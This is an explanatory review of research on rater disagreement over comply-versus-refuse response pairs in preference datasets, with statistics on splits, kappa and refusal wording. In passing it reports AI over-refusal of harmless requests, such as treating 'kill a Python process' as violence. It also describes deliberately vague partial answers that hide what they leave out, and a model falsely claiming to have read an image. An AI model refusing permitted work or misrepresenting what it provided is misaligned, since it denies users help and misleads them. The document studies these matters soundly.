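# Rater disagreement over refusing or complying with borderline requests to language models

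## Comparison pairs, borderline requests and what counts as a split

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, first on large amounts of existing text and then on human choices. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, crowd worker, expert or chat platform user, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. After many thousands of these picks, the model tends to produce the kind of response that raters pick. Most requests are harmless, and a few are plainly dangerous. Borderline requests fall in between, where harm is possible but not clear, so reasonable people disagree about answering them. One response to a borderline request may help while the other declines, and raters can easily disagree about which is better. What a model learns about refusing depends partly on how developers handle these disagreements.

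### From a pair to a trained model

MultiPref, a public dataset of roughly 10,000 comparison pairs, includes two responses to the question "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One response states that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train or correct a pet. The other starts to list acceptable methods. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement over refusals. Either vote seems defensible, because the question could come from someone who is about to hit a dog or from a new owner who wonders whether a tug on the leash is allowed.

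To turn such a pair into training data, a developer needs raters and guidelines, which are written instructions for judging the responses. Each rater reads the request and both responses and records a preference. MultiPref has four verdicts per pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, each verdict also includes a label for whether the preference was clear or slight, and separate choices for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

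The four verdicts are usually combined by majority vote into a single preference for the pair, called the majority label. If three raters preferred the response that rejects the premise and one preferred the list, the majority label doesn't record the fourth rater's disagreement. Often only one rater judges each pair, so disagreement can't appear in the data and the recorded preference depends on which rater got the item. *ResponseRank* imitates this typical setup by drawing one of MultiPref's four verdicts at random for each training pair.

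Developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and one response and returns a score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, commonly through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The language model then responds to more requests, the reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Because the reward model also scores responses to requests that no rater saw, a label on the pet question may affect how the language model responds to other questions about hurting animals. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pair labels, using methods such as direct preference optimization.

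Raters largely decide for themselves what "better" means. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022, they asked raters for the more helpful and less harmful response. As von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cannot or Should Not?*, that left the raters to define both words implicitly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list the procedure's assumptions: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the votes recovers a true signal when raters disagree. They think these assumptions are plausible when one response is clearly better than the other. The assumptions are harder to justify for borderline requests.

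A split is a pair on which raters of the same panel prefer different responses. A tie doesn't count as a preference, so one preference and three ties do not make a split. Zhang and colleagues study a narrower class, diverging preferences, in which raters prefer different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. Two slight votes for the list of methods against two slight votes for rejecting the premise would be a split but not a diverging preference. It is sensible to leave out pairs on which nobody cared much, but doing so also leaves out mild disagreements about caution.

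### From full compliance to refusal

Responses can fall between the yes and no of the pet pair. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how users react to refusals, sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and three ways of declining. It has no separate category for the hedge, a response that answers but adds warnings, disclaimers or qualifications. The table below adds this category and gives an invented answer to the pet question for each type.

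| Type | What the response does | Invented answer to the pet question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance | Gives what the user asked for | Lists physical methods and explains how to use them |
| Hedge | Answers, with warnings or qualifications | Lists the same methods and warns that they can injure or frighten the animal |
| Partial compliance | Gives general or limited help and leaves out the specific or risky part | Talks about firmness and routine, names no physical method |
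| Refusal with an alternative | Declines and offers something related | Declines, then suggests training with rewards |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | Declines because physical punishment can hurt the animal |
| Bare refusal | Declines without elaboration | "I can't answer that." |

The real response in MultiPref does not fit neatly into any row. It withholds the methods, so it works as a refusal with reasons. But a rater could also read it as a direct answer, that no physical methods are acceptable, and prefer it for being correct.

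Researchers define "refusal" differently. Zheng and colleagues include partial compliance, by which they mean a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague. Von Recum and colleagues also include responses that decline only part of an instruction. Hedged but compliant answers can be hard to classify too. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks chatbot exchanges for harm and refusals, and most of the response types that an early version got wrong were compliant answers with caveats or warnings. Figures for how often a model refuses, or how often raters prefer refusals, therefore mean little unless the reader knows what counted as a refusal.

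A request is often borderline because its text leaves something out, such as the user's motive. Zheng and colleagues wrote requests that look neutral and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. One asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time, and the user is either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wants material to turn against particular groups. The model receives the same words in both cases, and so does a rater unless the task supplies the motive. Two raters who imagine different users will probably vote differently without disagreeing about any principle.

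A model may refuse a request out of inability rather than caution. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish refusals where a model *should not* do something (because it is illegal or exposes private information) from those where it *cannot* (because it lacks the skill, the information or the means to produce an image). MultiPref includes a "cannot" case in which the prompt is a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One response says the expression is impossible to evaluate, and the other attempts it. Preferring the attempt is not evidence of how much risk a rater tolerates.

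The two kinds can also mix, as when a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, and raters may not be able to tell which kind they are looking at. In a study by von Recum and colleagues, four raters independently categorised 501 refusals. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, while 10.2% of cases drew four or more different categories. The sample over-represented unusual items, so agreement should be higher on ordinary data. One frequent reason for the confusion was that the model had declined without giving a clear reason.

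### Harmful request, unsafe response, better response

Raters of a borderline exchange can face at least three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether a response is unsafe, and which of two responses is better. The answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that replies that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence has produced a safe response, but it has over-refused, meaning it refused a request it should have answered. A safety label on the response would not catch this, so they had raters judge request harm, response harm and refusal separately. Three raters labelled each exchange in the test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is what chance would give, 1 is perfect), was higher on whether the response was a refusal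 (0.72) than on whether the request was harmful (0.55) or the response was harmful (0.50). Von Recum and colleagues set aside the separate question of whether a refusal was deserved, because it depends on ethics, law and culture.

Raters can answer the wrong question even when the instructions are clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. Their task was to judge the safety of the chatbot's response. A small set of readable rules fitted to each rater's labels showed that some raters systematically marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even where the chatbot had responded safely. Someone who took those labels as judgments of the responses would conclude that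 these raters were exceptionally strict.

Raters can also prefer a model whose answers they more often score as unsafe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 blinded comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing harmlessness score (−1 or lower) in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8%. The more preferred models did not always fail more often, since DeepSeek-Chat ranked third in preference and had the lowest failure rate, 5.0%. The models also faced different mixes of cases, so comparisons between any two are shaky. But the clinicians were plainly weighing more than harm when they chose.

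Preferring the helpful response does not imply that the refusal was a mistake. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a judge sorted responses into justified and unjustified refusals and into helpful, partial and harmful compliance. Under the judge's labels, the most common preference, found in 295 pairs, was for helpful compliance over a justified refusal. This combination never occurred under the paper's other labelling method, so the count reflects the method as much as the responses. It is still plausible for a borderline request, where refusing can be defensible even if helping is better.

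### Why raters might split

If the panel split two to two on the pet pair, the split could have several quite different causes.

The raters may have different caution thresholds. A rater's threshold, *t*, is the level of perceived harm above which she prefers a refusal, so she votes for the refusal when the harm she sees in the helpful answer, *h*, is greater than *t*. Two raters can disagree because one has a lower *t*, which is a difference in attitude. They can also have the same *t* but differ in *h*, perhaps because one of them trains dogs and knows which methods injure an animal. A single vote shows only whether *h* was greater than *t*.

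Or the judgment may be unstable, so that the same four people would vote differently next week. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered without having an opinion or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. A rater's vote can depend on whether she thinks first of a frightened puppy or a preachy chatbot. Showing her the pair again later would help reveal this instability.

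Repeating a comparison would not reveal differences in how raters read the guidelines, because each rater may apply her own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If asked to prefer the more helpful response, a rater who takes it to mean informative might favour an explanation of why punishment fails, while one who takes it to mean actionable might favour a list of things to do.

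There are also slips: a misread request, a click on the wrong button, or a misunderstanding of the task like the one in DICES.

Finally, raters may vote for reasons unrelated to refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as complexity, length and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements they examined. A helpful answer is usually longer than a bare refusal, so in a comply-versus-refuse pair, a rater who prefers detail can appear to tolerate risk. Similarly, in Elhassan and colleagues' analysis of the clinicians' choices, surface features such as length and clarity accounted for slightly more of the variation in preference than the scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

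These causes can overlap, and differences in interpretation are especially hard to separate from differences in attitude. Oesterling and colleagues observe that clarifying an ambiguous safety rule often means making a choice about values, so raters who seem to disagree about wording may in fact disagree about values. They still draw the distinction because the remedies differ. Raters who misunderstand the task need better training, and ambiguous rules need rewriting. If raters hold different views about harm, neither remedy will resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide how to accommodate those views.

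### An invented pool: 62% for refusing, 38% for helping

In a hypothetical example, a borderline request has two responses, a refusal and a full compliance. The rater pool, meaning the population from which a developer draws raters, is large. If everyone in the pool judged the pair once and nobody called a tie, 62% would prefer the refusal and 38% the full compliance. These invented figures represent a clear majority and a minority too large to be explained by a few careless votes.

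The same 62% vote for refusal can come from very different pools of raters. In the first, every rater has a fixed view, so 62% would always choose the refusal and 38% never would. In the second, every rater is undecided and has a 62% chance of choosing the refusal each time they vote. In the third, the guidelines mention both harm and helpfulness without ranking them; 62% of the raters put harm first and 38% put helpfulness first, but almost all would follow a ranking if they had one. All three pools can produce the same result in a single round of voting. Asking the same raters again would help identify the undecided pool, because many of its members would change sides. Adding an explicit ranking to the guidelines would bring the third pool close to agreement, but might do very little to change votes based on fixed views about harm.

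## How often raters split over complying and refusing

Nobody knows the real figures that correspond to the invented 62% and 38%. Researchers see the votes of a small panel at most, and many dataset makers collect only one vote per pair or publish only the combined label. Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to release the individual votes, which let them calculate how often raters disagree across all kinds of requests. They do not report the rate for pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses, and the figures they do report limit that rate only loosely.

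### Disagreement across all requests

MultiPref's 189 raters came through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for paid studies. Four of them compared each pair of responses directly, and each could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 US crowd workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI. These raters read both responses and scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred the preference from the gap between the scores. A one-point gap counted as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

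Suppose HelpSteer2 had included the pet question. A rater who gave 4 to the response rejecting physical discipline and 2 to the list of methods would have a significant preference for the rejection. Another rater, who gave 3 to the rejection and 4 to the list, would slightly prefer the list. Those two raters would make the pair a diverging preference, even if everyone else on the panel scored the responses equally.

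By this definition, raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The share of pairs with a split must be at least as high, since a split can also consist of only slight preferences.

Many of the disagreements were strong. Zhang and colleagues held back 500 MultiPref pairs for testing, and raters diverged on 178 of them. On 74 of the 178, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. There were only 127 pairs on which no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 141 on which most raters called a tie. HelpSteer2 raters agreed on one response more often, on 298 of 576 test pairs, and diverged on 147. When they diverged, strong preferences on both sides were about as common as in MultiPref (69 of the 147).

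It is hard to say why the rate is so much higher in MultiPref, because the rater pools, tasks, panel sizes and requests all differed. Some of MultiPref's requests come from a dataset that Anthropic built for training harmless assistants, so its raters probably saw more pairs in which refusing was a serious option.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who ignored the responses and clicked at random would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Von Recum and colleagues, who use it to study refusals, give the standard formula:

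κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of response pairs on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. If both raters choose the refusal half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If both instead choose the refusal on 90% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 82%, and they would have to agree on about 89% of pairs to reach the same kappa.

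Zhang and colleagues use weighted kappa because some disagreements are worse than others. MultiPref's options form a five-step scale, from "first response significantly better" through a tie to "second response significantly better". Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the votes, so the penalty is 1 for votes on neighbouring steps and 16 for votes at opposite ends. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

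Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the total penalty for disagreement was about 73% of the chance level in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. Both figures are low, but this could be because many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality, which lowers kappa even among raters who want the same things from a model. The kappas also cover every kind of request together, so agreement on refusals alone could be much better or much worse.

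### Ten sources of disagreement

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories from them. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the categories consistently. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in each category.

| Source of disagreement | What the responses differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
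| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task underspecification | Their reading of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise they assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | A refusal over possible harm | 16% | 0% |
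| Capabilities | A refusal over inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | One helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several sources of disagreement. For instance, a pair made up of a helpful answer and a one-line refusal could fall under both comply versus refuse and verbosity.

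The categories are also the coders' interpretations of other people's votes, and the coders did not always agree. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of categories was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. That is decent for a subjective task, but a category with only a few pairs could be considerably larger or smaller with different coders.

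MultiPref illustrates comply versus refuse with a good example of a borderline request. A user asks what concepts would suit a video game in which the player tries to overthrow the US government. One response apologises and declines, while the other calls the question fascinating and starts to answer it. Some raters might see a harmless question about game design, while others might see a pretext for a harmful request.

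But the four refusal categories overlap. The examples for safety (the pet question) and capabilities (the garbled sum) each pair a response that tries to help with one that declines, so the 5% for comply versus refuse may leave out some pairs that belong there. The share would be 25% if all the safety and capabilities pairs were also of this kind and no pair were counted twice. The true figure is probably between 5% and 25%, since some of the safety disagreements may be between two refusals.

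In the HelpSteer2 column, by contrast, the safety figure is zero, while the figures for capabilities and for comply versus refuse are both 4%. The simplest explanation is that the few refusals that divided HelpSteer2's raters concerned what a model could do and had little to do with caution. If so, the sample contains almost nothing useful for studying attitudes to borderline requests.

These percentages are based on very few cases. If the 5% for MultiPref comes from the working set of 100, it represents five pairs. (It can't come from the 50 newly coded pairs alone, since 5% of 50 is 2.5.) A standard 95% confidence interval for five cases in 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, even before allowing for disagreement among the coders.

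### From a share of disagreements to a split rate

The 5% is a share of all disagreements, so it doesn't show how often raters disagree about comply-versus-refuse pairs. These pairs could make up a small share of disagreements because they are rare, even if raters split over nearly every one. Similarly, motorcycles are involved in a small share of road accidents partly because there are few of them on the road, and that share doesn't show how dangerous they are to ride.

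What a developer would want to know is how often raters diverge, given that a pair is comply-versus-refuse. The table gives the reverse, how often a pair is comply-versus-refuse, given that raters diverged. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(diverge | comply-versus-refuse) = P(comply-versus-refuse | diverge) × P(diverge) / P(comply-versus-refuse)

In MultiPref, raters diverged on 39% of pairs, or about 3,900 out of 10,000. About 195 of those (5%) were comply-versus-refuse pairs. How often raters diverged on comply-versus-refuse pairs depends on how many the dataset contains in total. If it contains 400 (4% of the data), raters diverged on 49% of them. If it contains 500 (5%), they diverged on 39%, the same rate as for MultiPref as a whole. If it contains 800 (8%), they diverged on 24%.

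Zhang and colleagues do not report the total, so we can't finish the calculation. Uncertainty about the 5% adds to the difficulty, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the rate at which raters would disagree on comply-versus-refuse pairs in MultiPref.

| Share of diverging pairs that are comply-versus-refuse | If they are 4% of all pairs | If they are 8% of all pairs | If they are 16% of all pairs |
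| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 10% | 98% | 49% | 24% |
| 20% | Impossible | 98% | 49% |

One combination is impossible because it would need more diverging comply-versus-refuse pairs than the total number of such pairs. The other combinations give divergence rates from 12% to 98%, and both ends of that range are consistent with the published figures. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about 115 comply-versus-refuse pairs with diverging preferences. If comply-versus-refuse pairs made up 4% of the data, raters would have diverged on 24% of them. If they made up 2%, the rate would have been 48%.

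There is some reason to expect raters to disagree more often than average when one response complies and the other refuses. Two models will usually both help with a harmless request and both refuse a plainly dangerous one, so these pairs are more likely to come from borderline requests, which people judge differently. This inference seems plausible, but the votes might not support it. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests for silly reasons, and raters would then probably be close to unanimous in preferring the response that helps.

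Counting the comply-versus-refuse pairs in MultiPref would show how often its raters split over them, and Zhang and colleagues have already done part of that count. For a separate test of automated judges, they used a prompted language model to pick out the comply-versus-refuse pairs among the diverging pairs whose requests came from Anthropic's dataset. Running the same procedure on the pairs without diverging preferences would give the missing total, at least for that group of requests.

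Even then, the result would describe MultiPref and might not hold elsewhere, because the rate of disagreement on comply-versus-refuse pairs depends on which requests the dataset's makers chose and how often one of their models complied while another refused. For example, adding 1,000 requests for help with obvious crimes, each with a compliant response and a refusal that every rater prefers, would sharply lower the rate even if raters judged the existing pairs the same way.

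### Larger panels split more often

The reported rate of disagreement also depends on how many raters judge each pair. If a developer draws two raters at random from the invented pool, in which 62% prefer the refusal, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%. With four raters from the same pool, the chance that all prefer the refusal is 0.62⁴, about 15%, and the chance that all prefer full compliance is 0.38⁴, about 2%. That leaves an 83% chance that at least one rater is on each side.

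If a share *p* of the pool prefers one response and nobody calls a tie, a panel of *n* raters splits with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the invented pool and two pools with smaller minorities.

| Raters per pair | Pool divided 62 to 38 | Pool divided 90 to 10 | Pool divided 98 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% | 6% |
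| 4 | 83% | 34% | 8% |
| 5 | 90% | 41% | 10% |

The last column could represent a pool in which everyone agrees but each rater clicks the wrong button 2% of the time. Four such raters would still split on 8% of pairs. Some splits in any dataset with large panels are bound to come from misclicks, although Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes splits in which every preference was slight.

The 39% for MultiPref also depends on panel size. It is the rate among panels of four, and two raters would disagree less often. If nobody had called a tie and every disagreement had counted, the equivalent rate among panels of two would be between 20% and 22%, whatever the mixture of easy and divisive pairs. MultiPref does have ties, which would lower the figure for two raters further. Cohen's kappa avoids this problem because it compares raters two at a time, so adding more raters does not in itself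 raise or lower it.

The same caution applies to the estimate of 49% for comply-versus-refuse pairs. If every such pair had the same underlying division, and again nobody called a tie, four raters would split 49% of the time when the pool was divided roughly 85 to 15, which is far from even. Alternatively, about 59% of the pairs could be as contested as the invented one, with complete agreement on the rest. A developer might respond very differently to a modest minority dissenting on every pair than to disagreement confined to a particular set of requests. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the full count of votes for each pair, and preferably more than four raters.

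### Prompts predicted to divide raters

Zhang and colleagues found refusals far more often when they searched for disagreement in WildBench, a benchmark that tests language models on difficult requests from real users. WildBench doesn't include votes from a panel of raters, so they predicted where raters would disagree, using a reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 scores. This model estimates how likely a rater is to give a response each score from 1 to 5, rather than giving the response a single score.

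They multiplied the estimated probability of a 1 by that of a 5. The product is high when the model predicts that some raters will find a response terrible and others excellent. They then averaged the product over responses from the five models that ranked highest on WildBench, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5% of the benchmark. Twenty-one were comply-versus-refuse cases and 8 were underspecified requests. In all 21 comply-versus-refuse cases, WildBench's automated scoring favored the response that complied.

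The 42% share is far higher than the 4% that the coders found among HelpSteer2's diverging pairs, even though the model was trained on HelpSteer2. The formula may explain part of the gap. It gives more weight to extreme scores at both ends, so it tends to pick out responses that one rater could consider useless and another exactly right. A refusal fits that description better than an answer that is slightly too long. Disagreements over length are common but probably don't produce many pairs of 1s and 5s.

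The result deserves caution because the 21 cases are predictions that no panel voted on, and the detector was fairly weak. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 test pairs was 0.648, which means it had roughly a 65% chance of ranking a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. Guessing would score 0.5. A model can also put weight on both 1 and 5 because its prediction of the raters' reaction is uncertain, even if the raters would all agree.

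The examples in Zhang and colleagues' paper also mix different kinds of refusal. One of the three most divisive prompts is a request for a detailed fight scene between two video game characters, with sexual overtones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the story, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and offered to discuss the characters instead. Another is a request to solve an integral in a linked image. Claude claimed to have read the image and went ahead, while GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the problem. A disagreement about the integral, like one about the garbled sum, would have nothing to do with caution.

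Like the taxonomy, the WildBench count starts from disagreements. It gives the share of predicted disagreements that involve refusing, so it doesn't show how often raters would disagree about a refusal. Converting the 42% into a split rate would require knowing how many of the other roughly 950 prompts also produced a mixture of help and refusal.

### Disagreement about the refusals themselves

To count comply-versus-refuse pairs properly, one must first sort the responses by whether they refuse and why. Raters in the WildGuard study by Han and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether a response refuses. Deciding why it refuses is harder but necessary, because only refusals based on caution are relevant to borderline requests.

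All four raters in the study by von Recum and colleagues chose the same category in only 27% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which like weighted kappa compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of raters. One rater was a clear outlier, but even the rater who agreed best with the majority had an alpha of only 0.61.

The 27% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Raters could assign several of the scheme's 16 categories to one refusal, so a single extra label prevented unanimity. In more than 70% of cases, at least three of the four raters had a category in common. Some extra labels were also reasonable. When the model refused to write racist material, raters often chose the category for offensive content and added the one for hazardous information, because the model had given possible psychological harm as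 a reason for refusing.

Other refusals came without a reason, so the raters had to infer one from the request. If a model answers a request for someone's home address with "I can't help with that", the reason may be the person's privacy, or it may be that the model doesn't have the address. A rater who prefers the refusal could have either reason in mind, and her vote would be the same.

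## Partial answers, hedges and the wording of refusals

A rater who votes against "I can't help with that" may think the user deserved the information, or may just find the reply rude. A single comparison between complying and refusing can't distinguish these reasons, because it includes only one wording of the refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested how much the form of a response matters by keeping the requests fixed and varying how the chatbot withheld help.

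### One request, five kinds of response

Researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each person four mock chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, participants chose two topics and received a request and a motive for each topic, with one motive benign and the other malicious. They then read a pre-written GPT-4o response to each request and rated it on several 7-point scales. The eight responses per person produced 3,840 rated request-response pairs.

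Half of the responses were full compliance. The rest were divided equally among partial compliance and three kinds of refusal, and each participant saw one of each. In one group, the chatbot complied fully when the motive was benign and did not comply fully when it was malicious. In the other group, it did the reverse. The table shows the average difference in score between each of these four kinds of response and full compliance.

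| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Satisfaction was about 5.5 for full compliance, near the middle of the scale for partial compliance, and about 2 for the bare refusal. Of the four responses short of full compliance, partial compliance did best on every measure and the bare refusal did worst. Participants found offering an alternative slightly more helpful than giving reasons, but they found giving reasons slightly more appropriate.

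Partial compliance may succeed partly because it hides what it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o never to mention that anything was missing from these responses. Participants did notice a difference, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer (the bare refusal was 4.18 points lower). Yet they found it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons. Raters who saw the vague response next to a full answer would know what it left out, and might like it less.

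The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. The figure for motive understates its role because motive affected ratings of different responses in opposite directions, and these effects nearly cancel in an overall average. Adding up the published regression coefficients shows that participants rated a bare refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious, and full compliance about 0.3 points less appropriate. Whether the response suited the motive explained 1.3% of the variation, still far less than the kind of response did.

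Zheng and colleagues' regression doesn't support their further conclusion that people with malicious motives took refusals worse than people with benign ones. The regression can't separate the effects of motive, kind of response and group, because the first two together determine which group a participant was in. The combined coefficients avoid this problem, and they indicate the opposite for the bare refusal, which frustrated people about half a point less when the motive was malicious.

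Participants considered full compliance more appropriate than a bare refusal even when the user's motives were malicious. This is partly because the requests were low-risk questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the researchers screened the responses for harmful content. An accurate explanation of vaccines does little damage even if the reader is writing an anti-vaccine speech. If the full answer contained something risky, participants might judge partial compliance to be equally or more appropriate. Participants also played the user, whereas a paid rater usually judges a stranger's request.

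### The same average with and without splits

These averages don't show how often raters would split. Suppose 60% of raters score full compliance one point above partial compliance and 40% score it two points above. The average gap is 1.4 points, close to the gap in satisfaction that Zheng and colleagues found, and no panel would split. Suppose instead that 60% score full compliance three points higher and 40% score partial compliance one point higher. The average gap is again 1.4 points, but a panel of four would split 84% of the time.

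The individual ratings wouldn't settle this either, because no participant rated two responses to the same request. Someone who gave a bare refusal a 2 might have given the full answer a 1.

### Refusals with and without explanations

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on explanations for refusals, in which 599 participants each rated responses to 18 questions. Some participants saw no refusals, some saw two and some saw four, and the other responses were a mixture of true and false answers. Half of the participants who saw refusals read only that the system was unable to answer. The other half also read a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

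Among participants who saw two refusals, the explanation raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

All of these refusals were about being unable to answer. The questions came from a general benchmark covering subjects such as health, law and finance, and the researchers left out polarizing topics, so participants had no reason to weigh possible harm. An explanation about missing information puts the fault with the system, while an explanation about safety may imply that the user asked for something wrong. The gain could easily differ for safety refusals.

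In a rough comparison from Zheng and colleagues, refusals with reasons scored 0.77 points higher for satisfaction than bare refusals on a 7-point scale. Reasons helped even though half of the responses in that study withheld something. The explanations in the newer experiment may have lost their effect through repetition, because participants who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice. If so, a rater who has just read a dozen similar refusals might vote differently from one seeing the first, even if both have the same attitude to caution.

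Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Some raters may therefore vote for a helpful response because they want any answer at all. Nahar and colleagues expected people who dislike uncertainty to want this more, and measured that trait with a short questionnaire. People with high scores gave refusing systems worse overall evaluations, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same at low, average and high scores, at just over 1.9 points.

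### Hedges

There is less evidence about hedges, since Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write fully compliant responses without unnecessary hedging. The closest evidence comes from *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI advice. Across 378 ratings, trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. Their ratings of how much the disclaimers had influenced them averaged 3.25 and varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 0.86 for trust.

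People who report such different reactions to a warning might well disagree about which of two answers is better when only one has a warning, but no one in the study was asked to choose.

Whether a hedge satisfies a cautious rater probably depends on who she imagines is asking. A warning that certain methods can injure a dog might change what a well-meaning owner does, but it would not stop someone who wants to hurt the dog.

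### Two refusals to the same question

Raters also disagree when neither response helps. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this category, refuse versus refuse, with two responses to the MultiPref question "Why are latinos prvilaged?" [sic]. One explains that Latinos, like all people, can be both privileged and oppressed. The other apologises, corrects the assumption in the question and states that Latinos are not privileged. If the category's 20% share held across all of MultiPref's diverging pairs, it would contain about 780 pairs, four times as many as comply versus refuse.

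It is debatable whether either response to this question is a refusal. A rater who thinks the premise is false could consider the correction right and the general remarks evasive. Another could find the correction abrupt and the general remarks more thoughtful. Neither vote is much evidence of the rater's caution threshold, because neither response gives the user the explanation they asked for. Counting all disagreements over refusals as disagreements over caution would include many pairs like this one.

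A model could decline the pet question with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with "No physical punishment is acceptable for a pet", or with "Hitting an animal is cruel, and you should be ashamed of considering it." All three withhold the methods, but the first apologises, the second corrects the premise and the third lectures. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the wording of 16 models' responses to 200 harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical or legal reasons, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the model's own rules. More than half offered to help with something else, and 39% went on to provide an alternative. Refusals that provide an alternative are close to the safe partial answers some researchers want models to learn.

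OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. MultiPref dates from 2024, so raters comparing refusals from current models would see fewer apologies and might disagree about different things.

Moral advice in a refusal can easily be mistaken for an offer of help. In a test set used by Li and colleagues, human coders marked 20 refusals as suggesting a morally better course of action. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tried as a second automated classifier, identified only 6 of them and classed the other 14 as offers or examples of alternative help. Human raters could differ in the same way over a sentence like "Try rewarding good behaviour instead", which some pet owners would take as useful advice and others as a reprimand. The researchers collected no ratings from users,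 so their figures don't show which wording people prefer.

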